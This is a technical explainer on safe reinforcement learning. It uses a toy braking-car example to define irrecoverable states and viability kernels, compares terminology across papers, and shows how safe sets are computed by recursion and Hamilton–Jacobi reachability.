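# Recoverable and irrecoverable states in safe reinforcement learning

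## What makes a state irrecoverable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid situations its designer has ruled out, such as a robot on the floor after a fall or a car in contact with a pedestrian. The agent often has to avoid these situations even while it is still learning.

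A state is irrecoverable if nothing has gone wrong yet but nothing the agent does can stop it from going wrong. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast to brake in time will hit it, even though it has not done so yet. Engineers can usually specify the states in which something has already gone wrong, but irrecoverable states are harder to identify. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) describes their existence as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning, and much of the field consists of methods for finding and avoiding them.

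### The agent and its world

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T that gives the next state T(s, a) when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state must therefore include speed as well as distance, because a car ten metres away at walking pace has a different future from one at full speed. In many problems T gives probabilities over next states, but this section starts with the simpler deterministic case, where each action in a given state has exactly one outcome.

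A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent that follows a policy π produces a trajectory of states and actions and earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. Its discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the agent's expected return when it starts in s and follows π. Q^π(s, a) is its expected return when it takes action a in s and follows π afterwards.

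For the best possible policy these become V* and Q*, and Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′), where s′ = T(s, a) and the maximum runs over the next action a′.

Under Q*, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow. An agent that knew Q* would only need to pick the action with the highest value, and many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate Q* from experience. The set-up so far does not mark any state as off limits.

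### Three kinds of state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines irrecoverable states for deterministic systems. The engineer specifies a violation set, which contains every state that counts as a safety violation. A state s is irrecoverable if it lies outside the violation set but every infinite sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … from s eventually leads into it, where s₀ = s and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). All other states outside the violation set are safe, meaning that at least one sequence of actions from each of them avoids violation forever.

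The engineer chooses only the violation set. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* that this set and the dynamics together uniquely determine the other two sets. Thomas and colleagues do not ask the engineer to specify which states are irrecoverable, because that would require knowing the dynamics, which the agent often has to learn.

An older name for the safe set is the viability kernel. The term comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from 1976 and studies systems under constraints. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in the same sense, to mean the set of states from which some controller avoids failure for all time.

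By definition, some policy avoids violation forever from each state in the safe set. After one step, the same policy still avoids violation forever, so the next state is also in the safe set. Every state in the safe set therefore has at least one safe action, meaning an action whose next state is also in the set. An irrecoverable state has none, because if an action led into the safe set, the agent could take it and avoid violation from then on. An agent that leaves the safe set therefore can't return. Massiani and colleagues also note that the kernel is the largest safe set. An agent can also stay within some smaller sets forever, as a parked car can stay parked, and practical methods often use one of these instead.

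### A braking car

A toy car makes the division concrete. Its state consists of two whole numbers, the gap d to an obstacle and the speed v. At each step the agent changes v by −1, 0 or +1, though never below 0, and then d falls by the new v. The car is in violation when d is 0 or less. Here is full braking from two starting points that differ by a single unit of gap:

| Step | Start at d = 10, v = 5 | Start at d = 11, v = 5 |
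|---|---|---|
| 1 | v = 4, d = 6 | v = 4, d = 7 |
| 2 | v = 3, d = 3 | v = 3, d = 4 |
| 3 | v = 2, d = 1 | v = 2, d = 2 |
| 4 | v = 1, d = 0: violation | v = 1, d = 1 |
| 5 | | v = 0, d = 1: stopped |

Before it stops, the car covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units, so a gap of 10 is one too few. No cleverer choice exists, because braking at every step keeps the car as far back as it can be at every moment. The state d = 10, v = 5 is therefore irrecoverable and d = 11, v = 5 is in the safe set. (A calculation that works backwards from the violation set can settle the question for all states at once.)

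Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on what the agent can do as much as on the state it is in. If the brakes reduced the car's speed by 2 at each step, the car at d = 10, v = 5 would stop with 6 units to spare, even though the violation set is the same. Without brakes, every state in which the car is moving would be irrecoverable, whatever the gap.

The time to failure of an irrecoverable state is the largest number of steps for which the agent can delay the violation. For d = 10, v = 5, it is four. Holding the speed instead of braking would bring the crash forward to step two, but time to failure is defined for an agent that delays the crash as long as possible. Tan and colleagues define the same number as the smallest k for which the state is k-irrecoverable, meaning that it is sure to lead to the violation set within k steps whatever the agent does.

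Several theoretical results need a single upper bound on the time to failure across all irrecoverable states. Thomas and colleagues assume such a bound and use it to determine how far ahead a planner has to look. For a car, the time it takes to come to a complete stop is enough. The assumption is mild but does not always hold. In the toy car example, a state with speed v can have a time to failure of up to v − 1 steps, so a top speed of 30 gives a bound of 29, but without a top speed no single bound covers every state. Massiani and colleagues observe that smooth continuous-time models also often predict unbounded times to failure, though they add that these predictions do not match what people see in real systems.

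### Why forbidding violations is not enough

A rule that uses only the violation set, forbidding each action whose next state is a violation, can still lead the car to a state where every action violates. At d = 11, v = 5, the rule permits the car to hold its speed, because the next state, d = 6, v = 5, is not a violation. From there the rule forbids accelerating, which would close the gap entirely, but permits braking, which brings the car to d = 2, v = 4. Even braking to v = 3 then gives d = −1, so the rule forbids all three actions.

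The mistake happened two steps earlier, at d = 11, when the rule let the car hold its speed. Every choice after that only affected how soon the crash came. Massiani and colleagues note that a constraint to stay outside the failure set at each step can eventually become infeasible. To prevent this, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, require the agent to choose actions that ensure it will always have at least one safe action available later and will not end up in what they call a dead end.

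Even a perfect detector of violations can't replace knowing which states are irrecoverable, because it detects a violation only after the agent has lost the chance to prevent it. The delay between an action and the harm it causes also makes it harder for an agent to learn from rewards, because discounting shrinks the penalty. With γ = 0.9, a crash four steps ahead has about 66% of the weight of an immediate one. Thomas and colleagues built their algorithm around setting a penalty large enough to compensate for this.

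### Critical and supercritical states

An earlier paper divides the states more finely. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote in 2008 about the control of industrial plants, where an agent that experiments can damage expensive machinery. They attach harm to transitions instead of states. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. The states then fall into three grades:

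- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that can produce a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

If a crash counts as a fatal transition, the toy car at speed 5 passes through all of these categories as its gap shrinks. At a gap of 22 or more, the state is safe because the agent can brake, hold or accelerate and still stop in time. From 21 down to 16, it is critical because accelerating makes a crash unavoidable, though braking or holding does not. From 15 to 11, it is still critical, but only braking avoids a crash. At 10 and below, it is supercritical because even braking cannot prevent one.

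A critical state is thus fully recoverable, and differs from a safe one only in that at least one available action is wrong. Supervising an agent's next action can make a difference only in critical states, because any single action will do in a safe state and none will in a supercritical state of the toy car. These kinds of state are hard to tell apart by eye. In the simulated gas turbine that Hans and colleagues used to test their method, many states that look harmless by their current reward are already supercritical.

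Under their definition, a safe policy must bring the system from every critical state back to a safe one after finitely many non-fatal transitions, so avoiding fatal transitions forever is not enough. The toy car cannot meet this requirement from d = 11, v = 5. It ends up parked at d = 1, which is a critical state because accelerating there would be fatal, and it stays there forever without a violation. The requirement makes sense for a plant that a controller can return to its usual operating point, but it is too strict as a general test of recoverability.

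The similar term "safety-critical" has a different meaning in *SafeAdapt* (2026), where it describes states with at least one unsafe action, meaning an action that might make the very next state a violation. By this definition, the toy car's state at d = 11, v = 5 is not safety-critical, because no action causes a crash at the next step, but the hopeless state d = 2, v = 4 is. Hans and colleagues would class the first as critical and the second as supercritical.

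The word "guarantee" in the definition of a supercritical state matters when outcomes are random. If every action in a state carries a 1% chance of immediate damage and otherwise leads to permanent safety, no policy can guarantee avoiding damage, so the state is supercritical even though 99% of runs end safely. In a deterministic system, by contrast, a policy that cannot guarantee avoiding damage is certain to cause it.

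The same issue arises in defining the viability kernel for random systems. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) keeps the strict standard, admitting only states from which the agent can avoid failure with probability one. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, require a probability of at least 1 − δ over a limited number of steps, where δ is a small tolerance. From a state outside either kernel, failure may be certain or may just be more likely than the definition allows, so calling all such states irrecoverable would be an overstatement.

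### The same sets under other names

Terminology varies between papers, and some terms have a narrower meaning than they seem to. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, define "recoverable" relative to one backup policy, a simple trusted controller that takes over after the agent's next action. A state is recoverable if this controller brings the system into a region already known to be safe within a fixed number of steps and without a violation on the way.

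Suppose the backup policy for the toy car is full braking and the trusted region consists of stationary cars. At d = 11, v = 5, the car needs five steps to stop, so the state is not recoverable with a limit of four steps. With a limit of five, it is recoverable if the agent's next action is to brake, but not if it is to hold speed. A state may therefore be "irrecoverable" under this definition even though the car could recover with a different action or a higher step limit.

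| Source | Already violating | Not yet violating, but beyond saving | Able to avoid violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | safety violation | irrecoverable | safe |
| Tan and colleagues | unsafe | irrecoverable | indefinitely safe |
| Luo and Ma | unsafe | irrecoverable | viable |
| Massiani and colleagues | failure | part of the "unviability kernel", which also contains the failures | in the viability kernel |
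| Eisele and colleagues | unsafe, failure | safe but unviable | viable |
| Hans and colleagues | fatal (of a transition) | supercritical | critical or safe |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | safety violation | unrecoverable, dead end | persistently safe, feasible |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | outside the safe set | irrecoverable (by the backup policy) | recoverable (by the backup policy) |

The meaning of "safe" varies between papers and sometimes within one. Thomas and colleagues call a state safe if the agent can avoid violation forever from it. Luo and Ma call a state "user-specified safe" if it is outside the violation set, which includes irrecoverable states. Eisele and colleagues also use the word in this weaker way, and remark that the safety literature is inconsistent about it. Their example is a robot that has stumbled too far to catch itself but is not yet on the ground, a state they call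 safe but unviable. Thomas and colleagues use the symbol S_unsafe for the violation set alone, but the word "unsafe" in their text also covers irrecoverable states.

The claim that an agent "stays within the safe states" can therefore be about the present or the future, depending on how "safe" is defined. If the definition refers only to the current state, "safe" means "not violating". The stronger sense always involves some policy and a period of time.

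*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds the term "recovery set" for the state-action pairs whose estimated risk of a future violation exceeds a threshold. Despite its name, this is nearly the opposite of a set of recoverable states. When the agent's state and proposed action are in the set, a separate recovery policy takes control. Many of these pairs may still be recoverable, since a recovery policy would otherwise have little use. The risk estimate is based on the agent's current behaviour, not the best possible behaviour, so the set changes as the agent learns. It also changes when someone moves the threshold.

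### Irrecoverable and irreversible

A step is irreversible if the agent cannot return to the state it left, but such a step can be harmless. The toy car has no reverse gear, so it can never regain the gap it uses up, yet it can stay parked at d = 1 forever without a violation. A step from the safe set into an irrecoverable state is always irreversible, because any state from which the agent could return to the safe set would itself belong to that set.

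Some methods guard against irreversible steps instead of irrecoverable ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe earlier work that trains a reset policy, which returns the agent to its starting states, alongside the task policy, so that the agent learns only behaviours it can undo. They object that requiring a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. The toy car is an extreme case, because it could never move under such a rule.

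Their own motivating example is a robot that learns to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, it cannot undo the spill, and a person has to wipe up and put a new carton in place. The designer decides whether this is a violation. If the designer puts spilled milk in the violation set, the state becomes irrecoverable once the carton is toppling and the gripper can no longer catch it. Otherwise, the spill is merely irreversible.

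## Stating what counts as a violation and how surely it must be avoided

The toy car has a simple violation set, d ≤ 0, and brakes that always work. For a real system, the designer has to choose how to describe a violation and how much risk of one to accept. The designer makes these choices before working out which states are irrecoverable, and they can change the answer completely.

### Describing a violation

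The most direct way to define a violation is as a region of states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a function h(x) of the state and requires h(x) ≤ 0 at every time step, so the violation set is all states where h is positive. For the toy car, h = 1 − d would work. The value of h also measures how far into violation a state is, which a list of forbidden states does not.

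A designer can also define violations through a cost. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state a cost between 0 and 1 and count the state as a violation if its cost exceeds a threshold τ. The agent is not given the costs and gets only a noisy reading of a state's cost when it visits that state, so it has to learn the violation set as well as the dynamics. Hans and colleagues similarly use a reward threshold for industrial plants, but apply it to transitions. To express their criterion as a set of states, the designer can add a flag to the state that records whether a fatal transition has happened.

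Many experiments count a violation whenever the simulator would normally end the episode. Thomas and colleagues do this for three simulated robots (Hopper, Ant and Humanoid), whose episodes end when they fall over. For a fourth, the half-cheetah, they add the condition that its head must not touch the ground. They also remove the "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step the robot stays up, because it would build the safety requirement into the task reward.

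Sometimes nobody can write down the condition that defines a violation. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, give the example of a robot driving fast over rough ground. A simulator can show that the robot flipped or broke an actuator, but the engineer has no formula for the states in which that happens.

### Whether a violation is final

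Thomas and colleagues make violations absorbing in their theory, so an agent that enters the violation set never leaves. Tan and colleagues instead end the episode when a violation occurs. Either way, an agent can enter the violation set at most once per episode.

Pflueger and Everett also assume that the agent can never leave the violation set, and they use this to check proposed actions. If the simulator finds a path from the next state back to the current one, and the current state is not a violation, then no state on that path is a violation. In a deterministic system, the agent could also repeat this loop forever, so both states are in the safe set.

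The assumption suits a broken robot better than an overheated reactor, which can cool down again. *Viability of Future Actions* covers both cases. If an agent can leave the violation set, it can also return to the viability kernel after leaving the kernel, but only by passing through a violation. The paper's definition of the kernel counts only violations after the starting moment, so the kernel can include a violating state if some action leads directly from it to lasting safety.

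### Making the violation visible in the state

A violation set can depend only on what the state records, such as speed or a remaining budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If the state records only the car's position, the same state may be safe on one trip and irrecoverable on another. Once the designer adds the remaining charge, the violation set is every state in which the battery is empty and the car is away from a charger. A car with 25 km of charge left and 30 km to the nearest charger is then in an irrecoverable state, even though it is still driving normally.

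The same method works for any budget whose costs are never negative. The running total can only rise, so staying within the budget at the end is the same as staying within it at every step. If the limit changes, as a speed limit does along a road, the state must include the current limit or enough information to work it out.

One system may need several of these additions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three constraints for drones in a communications network. The drones must avoid collisions in every state, may have to keep average delay over a time window within a limit, and may have to maintain a battery reserve over the whole mission. Position and speed may be enough to check the collision constraint, but checking the limit on average delay also requires a record of recent delays.

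### Requirements that nothing can meet

Suppose the toy car is on a motorway, and the designer decides that stopping there is also a violation. The violation set is now every state with d ≤ 0 or v = 0. These two sensible-sounding rules together leave the safe set empty, because a car that may not stop uses up at least one unit of gap per step and eventually reaches the obstacle. Even the state d = 1,000, v = 1 is irrecoverable, although the car can delay the collision for 1,000 steps.

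Tan and colleagues say that if no useful safe region exists, the violation set is "too large" and the designer should reconsider it. For the motorway car, the designer could allow an emergency stop or give the car a lane to turn into. A smaller enlargement of the violation set only shifts the boundary of the safe region. For example, if the designer allows stopping again but forbids d ≤ 2 to leave a margin, a car at speed 5 needs a gap of 13 instead of 11.

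The safe set must also contain the states where the agent starts. Xiong and colleagues prove that, in their setting, some policy never violates the constraint if and only if the starting state is outside the set they call potentially unsafe. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) follow earlier work in making the agent's goal depend on where it starts. From a state in the safe set, the agent maximises reward without ever violating the constraint. From any other state, it tries to minimise the worst future violation. They stress that this does not guarantee recovery.

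Limits on the agent's actions also move the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states. If a designer halves the toy car's braking from 2 units per step to 1 for the passengers' comfort, the gap needed at speed 30 rises from 211 to 436. Eisele and colleagues describe a car on a slope that is bound to crash because its engine has too little torque to climb back up.

### A budget for violations or a ban on them

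Many safe reinforcement-learning methods do not forbid violations outright. They use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost c and a budget ξ to the ordinary decision process. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ,

where E is the average over all the ways an episode can go. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain its popularity by its similarity to the ordinary return. If rewards and costs have the same discount factor, an algorithm can combine them into a single weighted sum and learn one value function for it.

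*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) applies this to a process with a maximum temperature, where each step above the limit incurs a cost. The survey notes that the guarantee is only statistical, because the constraint limits the average cost over many episodes and does not prohibit any single violation. Suppose each violating step costs 1 and costs are not discounted. A budget of 0.1 then allows one violating step in every ten episodes, or ten in a row in one episode out of a hundred. Li and colleagues add that the average also runs over starting states, so a policy can meet the budget even if it fails when started from a few difficult ones.

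Some versions also let low-cost steps offset high-cost ones. Suppose an episode has ten steps and an allowance of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. If nine steps have a cost of 0.4 each and one has a cost of 1.0, the total is 4.6, which is within the limit even though one step used twice its allowance. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by counting only the excess at each step, so this episode has a violation of 0.5 that the other nine steps cannot cancel.

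Discounting creates another gap. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 0.007, so an agent certain to crash at that step would still meet a budget of 0.01.

A state-wise constraint applies to every state the agent visits and allows none of these trades. Between it and a budget on expected cost there are several intermediate forms. Wachi and colleagues compare seven in all, and the table shows how five of them differ when the cost is 1 in the violation set and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. (The other two are close variants.)

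| Requirement | Condition | What it can still permit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ 0.1 | One violating step in every ten episodes |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.01 for every t | An independent 1% risk at each step, so that 63% of 100-step episodes contain a violation |
| Joint chance constraint | P(any violation in the episode) ≤ 0.01 | One episode in a hundred spent almost entirely in violation |
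| Total cost with probability one | P(c₀ + c₁ + … ≤ 3) = 1 | Three violating steps in every episode |
| Limit at every step with probability one | P(cₜ ≤ 0) = 1 for every t | No violations, except with probability zero |

A budget of zero removes most of the difference, because costs are never negative and their expected total can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. A positive budget makes sense for costs that accumulate, such as fuel or wear, where allowing none would stop the agent from moving. For collisions, setting a budget means deciding how many are acceptable.

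Designers can also use a budget to limit the probability of violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want the agent to avoid violation throughout an episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violating steps, so a budget that keeps the expected number at or below δ keeps the probability at or below δ too.

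The reverse does not hold. Suppose a policy enters the violation set in 5% of episodes and then stays there for 100 steps. It meets a 5% limit on the probability of violation, but its expected number of violating steps is 5, a hundred times the 0.05 that the budget allows. The budget would rule out a policy that the designer was willing to accept. The two requirements are equivalent if the first violation ends the episode, since the number of violating steps is then 0 or 1.

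Mestres and colleagues found that discounting the costs worked better in practice, and they calculated how much it weakens the guarantee. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and an episode of 101 states, their formula gives a limit of about 8.6% on the probability of violation instead of 5%. With 1,001 states, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A stricter budget restores the original limit but makes the agent more cautious.

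The designer also has to decide when the requirement begins to apply. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with constraints that must hold with probability one even during training, for uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot achieve this.

### Worst case, probability one and accepted risk

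In the original toy car, from every state outside the violation set, either a crash was inevitable or the agent could be certain of avoiding one. Now suppose the brakes fail with probability 0.001 each time the agent uses them, leaving the speed unchanged for that step. The table gives the lowest crash probability any policy can achieve at speed 5.

| Gap at v = 5 | Lowest achievable chance of a crash |
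|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 11 | 0.5% |
| 16 | less than 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | unimaginably small, but above zero |

At a gap of 11, the car needs five successful braking steps in a row, and a single failure causes a crash. At 16, it can survive any one failure. However large the gap, the brakes could in principle fail at every step until the car hits the obstacle.

A worst-case standard requires the agent to avoid violation under every possible outcome, regardless of its probability. If the designer puts no limit on how often the brakes can fail, every moving car is irrecoverable and only parked cars are in the safe set. If the designer assumes at most one failure per stop, a car at speed 5 is in the safe set if the gap is at least 16. A worst-case guarantee therefore depends on which failures the designer considers.

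Requiring avoidance with probability one gives the same result here as requiring it in the unlimited worst case, because any route to a crash has a finite number of steps, and if each step has some chance of happening, so does the whole route. The two standards can differ if the worst case includes events of probability zero, or if the designer has a list of possible disturbances but no probabilities for them.

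Xiong and colleagues base their definition on which next states are possible, meaning those with any probability above zero. For an episode of H steps, they start with the violation set at the last step and work backwards. A state is potentially unsafe at step h if it is potentially unsafe at step h + 1, or if every action has at least one possible next state that is potentially unsafe at step h + 1. An action is safe if none of its possible next states is potentially unsafe at the next step.

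With the unreliable brakes, a car at d = 16, v = 5 is potentially unsafe in a long episode, although it would stop in time in more than 99.998% of attempts. If the gap is more than 5H, however, the car cannot reach the obstacle within the episode's fixed length of H steps, even if the brakes never work.

Thomas and colleagues suggest a definition whose strictness can be adjusted through a probability threshold p. For each state s, they define ν\*(s) as the lowest probability, over all policies, that an agent starting from s ever enters the violation set. A state is p-irrecoverable if ν\*(s) ≥ p, and p-safe otherwise. They define the same terms for an action in a given state by assuming the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards.

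At d = 11, v = 5, the minimum is about 0.005. The state is therefore p-irrecoverable for p = 0.001 but p-safe for p = 0.01. At d = 10 it is p-irrecoverable for every p, because a crash is certain. In a deterministic system ν\* is always 0 or 1, so the choice of p makes no difference and the original definition returns. Thomas and colleagues offer this as a possible extension and did not test it. (Whether a failure penalty can enforce a non-zero limit on risk is a separate problem.)

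### Risk that builds up over time

A parked toy car is at no risk, but many systems have no risk-free state. Suppose a drone flying in gusty wind has a 0.001 chance of crashing at each step, even with the best control. Its chance of surviving T steps is 0.999ᵀ, so the chance of a crash is about 9.5% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. The chance of a crash approaches 1 as T grows, so with no time limit ν\* is 1 everywhere and every state is p-irrecoverable for every p. The safe set is then empty, and the definition puts a drone in steady flight in the same class as one about to hit a wall.

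This is why definitions for noisy systems often include a time limit. Eisele and colleagues assume noise with no maximum size, which they say rules out statements about an infinite future. Their viability kernel therefore covers only T steps and tolerates a failure risk of up to δ. For the drone, T can be up to 51 steps if δ is 0.05, but only 10 if δ is 0.01. To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of flight at 50 decisions per second, the designer would have to reduce the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

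If the time limit T is too short, however, some states that are certain to fail will count as viable. With reliable brakes, the toy car at d = 10, v = 5 can delay its crash until step four, so that state counts as viable if T is 3. T must therefore be at least the time to failure of the states the designer wants to exclude, but every extra step adds to the risk from noise. In a system with slow failures and frequent disturbances, there may be no T that works well unless the designer also accepts a larger δ.

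Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk either. Suppose another drone can land at any time with no risk, or fly on for one more step with a 0.9% chance of crashing. With p = 0.01, flying on is p-safe at every step, because the drone could still land immediately afterwards. But if it flies on 100 times, its chance of crashing is about 60%. Each check assumes that the drone will act as safely as possible after that step, which here means landing, but it keeps flying instead.

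Eisele and colleagues avoid this problem within T steps by also defining viable policies, whose risk from every viable state must stay within δ. But the allowance resets after T steps, so with δ = 0.05, a policy that uses all of it in each of ten successive periods has a 40% chance of failure overall. A designer who wants a single limit for a whole mission can set T to the mission's length or include the risk already taken in the state, as with the charge used by the electric car.

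## Computing the irrecoverable set when the dynamics are known

The definition of an irrecoverable state refers to every infinite sequence of actions, and no program can try them all. A program that has the transition rule T can instead check one step at a time, because every state in the safe set has at least one safe action and an irrecoverable state has none. The program repeats this check until the result stops changing.

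### Deleting states until nothing changes

The program starts with K₀, the set of all states outside the violation set. It deletes every state from which no action leads to a state in K₀, because an agent there will be in violation one step later. The remaining states form K₁. From some of these, the only actions that lead to K₀ may lead to states the program has just deleted, so it repeats the check with K₁ in place of K₀. It stops when a round deletes nothing.

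Let Pre(K) be the set of states from which at least one action leads into K. Each round is then

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ).

The sets can only shrink, because a round keeps only states that were already in Kₖ. Each Kₖ contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid violation for the next k steps. This is true of K₀. If it is true of Kₖ, then from any state in Kₖ₊₁ the agent can take an action that leads to a state where it can last k more steps, so it can last k + 1 in total. Conversely, if the agent can last k + 1 steps from a state, its first action must lead into Kₖ, so the round keeps that state. Round k therefore deletes the irrecoverable states whose time to failure is k.

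### The recursion on the braking car

For the toy car, each round raises the gap that a given speed requires. The table shows what the gap d must exceed for the state to survive.

| Round | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

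At v = 5, the car's best action is to brake to 4, which uses 4 units of gap, so round 1 requires d > 4. After braking, the car is at speed 4, where round 1 requires a gap of more than 3, so round 2 requires d > 4 + 3 = 7. Every entry is v − 1 plus the entry one row up and one column to the left. The requirement at v = 5 goes from 0 to 4, 7, 9 and 10, and then stops rising.

At any speed v, the final requirement is (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, so the safe set of the toy car is

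d > v(v − 1)/2.

A car that satisfies this rule still satisfies it after braking, because its gap and the required gap both fall by v − 1: v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2. A car that breaks the rule will crash even under full braking, which is the best it can do.

The requirement for speed v stops changing after v − 1 rounds, so the number of rounds equals the bound on the time to failure. Without a top speed, the program never finishes because every round deletes some faster states, although each state's status stops changing after finitely many rounds.

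Stopping after too few rounds has the same effect as setting too short a time limit. After k rounds, the program still accepts every irrecoverable state whose time to failure is more than k. For example, it still accepts d = 10, v = 5 after three rounds.

### When the limit is the safe set

If there are finitely many states, the procedure must stop, and the states that remain form the safe set. Each remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the agent can stay among them forever. The procedure also never deletes a state in the safe set, because the agent can avoid failure for any number of steps from there.

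With infinitely many states, the procedure may run forever, and the states it never deletes can include irrecoverable ones. For example, suppose an agent must choose a whole number n, after which it waits n steps and then crashes. It can outlast any given number of steps by choosing a larger n, so the procedure never deletes its starting state. But every choice ends in a crash, so that state is irrecoverable.

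Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions that rule out such cases:

- K₀ is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary.
- The set of actions is non-empty and compact. If actions are lists of numbers, this means that the numbers have limits and that the agent can use the limiting values themselves.
- The dynamics are continuous, so a small change in state or action makes only a small change in what happens next.

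In their proof, they take a state that survives every round and consider the actions that lead from it into Kₖ. For each k these actions form a non-empty compact set, and the sets are nested because the Kₖ shrink. Nested non-empty compact sets have a point in common, so a single action leads into every Kₖ. The next state therefore also survives every round. The same argument applies there, so the agent can avoid violation forever.

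The agent that chooses a whole number n fails the compactness condition because n has no upper limit. Real motors and brakes have limits, so the continuity condition is more likely to fail, for example when a walking robot's foot hits the ground and its speed jumps. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that switch between modes of motion in this way, and notes that no algorithm can find the exact sets for every such system.

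The theorem also covers random outcomes if we define Pre(K) as the set of states with an action that leads into K with probability one. The limit is then the set of states from which the agent can avoid violation with probability one. This set is empty for some noisy systems.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The recursion only determines whether a state is in the safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, also computes how large a safety margin the agent can maintain. The designer supplies a margin l(s) that is negative in the violation set and zero or positive elsewhere, usually the signed distance to the set's boundary. The value V(s) is the smallest margin along the trajectory from s when the agent acts to maximize that minimum. If V(s) is negative, even the best trajectory enters the violation set, so s is irrecoverable or already in violation. Otherwise,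 s is in the safe set.

In discrete time, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the value satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(T(s, a)) }, where the maximum runs over the actions a.

The Bellman equation for rewards adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows. Here a minimum replaces the sum, so a large safety margin later cannot offset a violation now.

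For the toy car, l = d − 1 is a suitable margin. The car comes closest to the obstacle when it stops, so for a moving car under full braking

V = d − 1 − v(v − 1)/2.

At v = 5 this gives −1 for a gap of 10, 0 for a gap of 11 and 9 for a gap of 20. The same function also gives the safe set for stricter requirements, without running the program again. If the designer forbids d ≤ 2 instead of d ≤ 0, the new safe set is every state with V ≥ 2.

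To compute V, the program sets V₀ = l and repeatedly applies Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ l(s), max Vₖ(T(s, a)) }. The states with Vₖ ≥ 0 are exactly those in Kₖ, so this recursion finds the same sets as the earlier one and also gives each state a value.

The starting point matters because V is not the only solution of the equation. If no margin is ever below −10, a function equal to −10 everywhere also satisfies the equation, but it would class every state as irrecoverable. Starting from l and working downwards gives the correct solution, which is the largest. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not bring different initial guesses closer together. Methods that learn V from data often add a discount factor for this reason.

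In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a model car on a race track in a six-by-four-metre space. The state has five variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. As speed increases, the safe set shrinks away from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to slow down or turn. The car must not drop below 0.1 metres per second, but its safe set is not empty, because it can keep driving round the track.

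A discrete-time calculation checks only the moments when the agent acts. A fast drone could be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next, so neither state is a violation even though the drone has hit the wall. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider what happens between steps too.

### Planning for the worst disturbance

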